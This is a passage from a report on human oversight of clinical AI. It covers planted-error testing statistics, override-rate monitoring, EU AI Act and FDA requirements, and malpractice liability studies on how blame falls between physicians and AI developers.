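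*TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness*, congressional testimony by Grover (2016), reports that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no results in the 2013 fiscal year from threat image projection, which tests screeners by inserting images of threats into X-ray scans. Some had switched projection off because it didn't work with their new X-ray machines. The Transportation Security Administration also ran covert tests with local role players. When an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse, and officials said the early results supported their suspicion that the local tests had not stayed secret. A hospital department that plants its own errors and reports its own scores could easily have the same problem.

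*Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* (Phelps, Callen and colleagues, 2018) surveyed members of an American association of university radiologists about using fictional patients to monitor performance. Of the 153 who replied, 31% were in favour and 44% against. Their most common worries were time away from clinical work (89%) and confusion when a radiologist tried to telephone someone about an abnormal result (84%), and 72% mentioned fear of liability in court. Only one in ten of those invited replied, so the true balance of opinion may differ. The study that inserted 100 mammograms into ordinary screening work shows that a hospital can plant test cases for research. Nobody seems to have published results from a hospital that routinely plants errors among AI outputs.

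### Why forty errors are not enough

Suppose a hospital plants 40 errors and its reviewers catch 30. The catch rate is 75%, but another 40 errors could easily have given a different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With $\hat p$ for the share caught, $n$ for the number planted and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

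For 30 out of 40, that is about 60% to 86%.

| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| 36 of 40 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| 300 of 400 | 75% | 71% to 79% |

If reviewers caught 36 of 40 errors, a hospital still could not certify that their catch rate is at least 80%. Splitting the 40 errors into four kinds would leave only ten of each, too few to learn much about any kind. The hospital also could not reliably detect a decline. If reviewers caught 30 errors in one round of 40 and 24 in the next, the difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could produce.

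Pooling results across a department gives a larger sample, but if the doctors differ much in skill, showing 400 errors to ten doctors gives a somewhat less precise estimate than the formula assumes. Judging each doctor separately takes far longer. If a doctor signs 20 notes a day and the hospital plants errors in 2% of them, she will need about 100 working days to see 40 planted errors.

Buser and colleagues worked out how many projections an airport needs to rank its screeners. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A test $k$ times as long as one with reliability $r$ has a reliability of

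$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

so doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises it to 0.82. The usual advice is to have at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. Averaged over eight half-year periods, reaching 0.7 took 125 projections per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. The number grew as screeners improved, because their scores bunched together near the top. At two planted errors per 100 notes, the doctor above would need more than two years to see 214. Planted errors are therefore a practical way to evaluate a department's process, and a poor basis for disciplining one of its doctors.

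### Faults that no single reviewer can see

Few of the clinicians in the heart-sound experiment noticed even a total collapse in the AI's performance. A slower decline, for instance after a software update or a change of scanner, may be impossible for one person to notice, however attentive.

Suppose a model's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors and override 4% of the correct outputs. A clinician who reviews 100 outputs a month will override about seven before the change and between eight and nine after it, which is well within her normal variation. Fifty such clinicians will together override about 340 before and 424 after. Chance would usually move the total by less than 40, so a rise of 84 is clear evidence of a change. A hospital can therefore use override rates to detect that something has changed, even though they don't measure the share of errors that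 reviewers catch. A higher rate doesn't identify the cause, because reviewers may simply have become stricter. The rate might also not rise if reviewers lost confidence in their own judgement as the model got worse, and so overrode fewer of its errors. To check whether the model has got worse, the hospital could compare a random sample of outputs with the source records. In 500 outputs, it should find about 25 errors at the old rate and 40 at the new one.

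Some monitoring doesn't need a reference answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers track shifts in how common a finding is and in the mix of patients. If software that usually marks 10% of mammograms starts to mark 7%, someone should investigate. The patients may have changed rather than the software, so it also helps to rerun a fixed set of cases with known answers after every update.

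A system can have a low overall error rate and still work badly for one group. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes checking individual outputs from checking whether a system works across groups. Its example is software that evaluates job interviews and may misjudge people whose first language isn't English, or whose recordings are poor. An AI scribe could also work less well for some patients. Suppose it makes errors in 15% of notes for a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and in 4% of notes for everyone else. The overall rate is about 5%, and a doctor who sees two or three patients from that group a week is unlikely to notice the difference.

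The hospital should decide in advance what will make it stop using a model. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes triggers such as one serious error attributable to the system or an error rate above a set threshold, and recommends recording the software version with every incident. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether these steps reduce harm. Sensitive triggers also cause false alarms. If a hospital checks 20 independent measures every week and investigates any that rises two standard deviations above normal, it will have a false alarm about every two weeks, and its staff may learn to ignore the alarms.

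## What do regulators and courts expect of the reviewing clinician?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). The European and American rules differ in what they require of clinicians, hospitals and developers, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

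### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval before sale, such as most software that reads scans. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override it or switch it off. Developers must also enable that person to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

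Article 26 sets duties for those who use the system, such as hospitals. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) describe the main ones in *The EU AI Act*. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

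Awareness of automation bias is a weak defence by itself, since many people in the tissue-sample experiments knew that the AI made errors and still followed some of them. Under Article 14, the overseer is also expected to notice malfunctions, but few clinicians in the heart-sound experiment reported them without prompting. Hospital monitoring under Article 26 partly makes up for this, because it can reveal a decline in the system's performance that no single clinician would see.

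The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Article 14 generally requires two people to verify each match separately, but it has no such rule for medical devices.

Hospitals don't yet have to meet these duties for medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act so that Articles 14 and 26 apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Shortly before the change, Dennstädt and colleagues urged hospitals to prepare for August 2026 and cited a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

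A device already on the market in August 2028 will be exempt from these duties until its developer significantly changes the design, and hospitals can keep buying new copies until then. However, systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Hospitals must already support their staff's AI literacy, but the amended Act doesn't require them to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

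Article 14 may also end up covering less, because the Commission can now limit it for devices where device law gives equivalent protection. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes that EU device law has no specific requirement for human oversight, so it is hard to see what would currently count as equivalent. But according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for these products. The July amendment does not let the Commission limit Article 26, so for now the hospital's duty to appoint competent reviewers looks more secure than the developer's duty to design devices they can oversee.

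### The FDA and independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps to determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
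3. It supports health professionals with recommendations and does not direct their judgement.
4. It enables them to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026) and issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. The agency recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, how they built it and how well it performed in validation. The output should also identify unknowns, such as missing data.

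Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have to act quickly. So a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can be exempt from oversight, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't.

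The FDA has also become more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. It still counts such software as a device, but does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis. A clinician should then review, revise and finalise the draft.

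In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a list misled radiologists more often than a single answer did, so a list isn't necessarily safer. Information about the software doesn't always help either, because a high advertised accuracy can make clinicians doubt themselves, as may have happened in the heart-sound experiment.

The larger weakness is that the fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. The FDA mentions usability testing only as something that some developers may need. A product can therefore fall outside its oversight without anyone having measured whether clinicians catch the product's errors. The physicians who missed two-thirds of the faulty message drafts could have reviewed the basis of each one, since they had the patient's message in front of them. (Software that reads scans remains under FDA oversight however easy it is to review,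 because it fails the first criterion.)

### Blame for following and blame for refusing

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. Its 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds physicians ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for harm that results. Doctors should be able to give a reason for following or departing from an AI's recommendation.

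Jurors may not treat the two decisions so evenly. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, reports on a study of simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025. AZmed, a radiology software company, describes the study's design. The researchers asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Five versions of each story varied whether an AI had also read the scan, whether it agreed with the radiologist, and whether participants learned its error rate.

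| What participants read | Found against the radiologist: brain bleed | Found against the radiologist: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | |

Even if the participants were split into ten equal groups, one for each version of each story, the gaps between the first two rows are unlikely to be due to chance. But agreeing with the AI was far from full protection, since at least half of the participants still blamed a radiologist who had agreed with a wrong output.

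It may be reasonable to judge the radiologist more harshly when the AI flagged the abnormality, because a correct flag is evidence that the bleed was visible and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. The effect of the error rate is harder to defend. If half of the flags are false, half are still correct, which hardly justifies dismissing a flag. Participants may have stopped thinking of the AI as infallible.

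The stories also leave out cases where the clinician was right to disagree with the AI. When a radiologist dismisses a false flag, the patient avoids a needless test and nobody sues, so almost all the legal risk she sees comes from the flags she dismisses wrongly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's view that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. He worries that doctors will order extra scans to protect themselves. If they followed up every flag, their review would no longer filter out any of the software's false alarms.

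A later study by the same team tested whether a different reading procedure would reduce the blame. Penn State reports that it used the same hypothetical case. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% blamed one who looked at it twice, though both missed the bleed. The jurors evidently gave credit for a more careful procedure, whether or not it makes a miss less likely. In the experiments described earlier, clinicians who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's did not reliably catch more errors, so adopting a second reading could improve a hospital's legal position more than its patients' safety.

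The bias towards following the AI may depend on what it recommends. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient came to harm. Accepting advice to give standard treatment reduced the physician's liability. Rejecting advice to give non-standard treatment offered no similar protection, even though the physician then gave the standard treatment.

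All these participants read short written scenarios, without lawyers arguing both sides. Bettelheim also notes that there are few legal precedents on AI in malpractice. The results may not apply in countries without civil juries. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with a randomised trial focused on legal systems where court-appointed experts decide liability.

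### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over. The pilots had confusing instruments and little recent practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they lost control. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on their mistakes.

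In research on blame in medicine, physicians consistently appeared more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that responsibility shifts unduly to human operators because people see them as controlling the technology.

A contract can have the same effect. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If courts generally uphold such clauses, a developer can cite the reviewer's presence as a legal defence without showing that reviewers catch the tool's errors.

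The idea describes who gets blamed, but the operator may still be at fault. A doctor who signs a note without opening it has chosen not to check it. A doctor who reads the note carefully and misses a plausible error has much less control over the outcome, although her signature looks the same.

### Four conditions for oversight

The four conditions mentioned earlier (knowledge, time, authority and a practical way to intervene) come from a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026), summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that a clinician's involvement is not meaningful oversight without these conditions, and ask hospitals to plan for them from the purchase of a system until its retirement.

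The current rules cover some of these conditions better than others. Article 26 of the AI Act requires competence, training and authority, and Article 14 requires a way to override or stop the system. Article 26 does not explicitly mention time, although the "necessary support" it requires could be read to include it. The FDA considers time when a decision is urgent, but a doctor signing 20 notes at the end of a clinic may have no more time for each one than a colleague in an emergency.

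A hospital can meet all four conditions and still have reviewers who miss errors. The AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial came close to having all four, with over 12 minutes for each patient and the freedom to ignore GPT-4o, but those who received flawed recommendations still scored well below the rest. The four conditions seem necessary to hold reviewers responsible fairly, but a hospital would still have to test whether its reviewers catch errors.

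### Who should be responsible?

There are good reasons to keep some responsibility with the clinician. She can examine the patient, ask another question and notice that a recommendation doesn't suit this person. If she were never liable, she might check less carefully, and the patient might have nobody to hold responsible for the decision. Patients also expect a doctor to be involved. In a survey cited by *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist needed to oversee AI.

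But legal responsibility prevents errors only if the person who bears it can do something about them. The first invented reviewer misses 20 of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. If the developer halved the model's error rate and she still caught 60%, she would miss ten. To miss only ten without that improvement, she would have to catch 80% of the original errors, and there is no good evidence that fear of a lawsuit would help her do so.

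*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party can control. Developers would be responsible for documenting a system's limits and validating its updates. Hospitals would be responsible for choosing the system, testing it locally, training staff and monitoring it, and clinicians for interpreting its output for their own patients. *Beyond Automation* similarly argues that a signature at the end of the process should not settle who is responsible. Under such a scheme, a doctor who ignored an obvious contradiction in the chart would still be at fault, but her hospital would share the blame if it gave her 30 seconds per note and never measured what she missed.

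In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the harm its errors cause. AI companies would also have to carry liability insurance and publish performance data. Hospitals generally agree that developers should monitor their systems, since outsiders can struggle to find their flaws. The device makers' trade group, AdvaMed, opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

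The protection for physicians would depend heavily on what "as intended" means. Developers commonly intend a clinician to review every output and correct its errors. If a court treated a missed error as proof of improper review, the doctor would lose the protection when she needed it. If any signature counted as proper review, a doctor who never read the drafts would be protected too. A law could avoid both results by specifying a reasonable check for each kind of output, such as comparing the doses in a note with the chart, and leaving the hospital and developer responsible for errors that such a check would not find.
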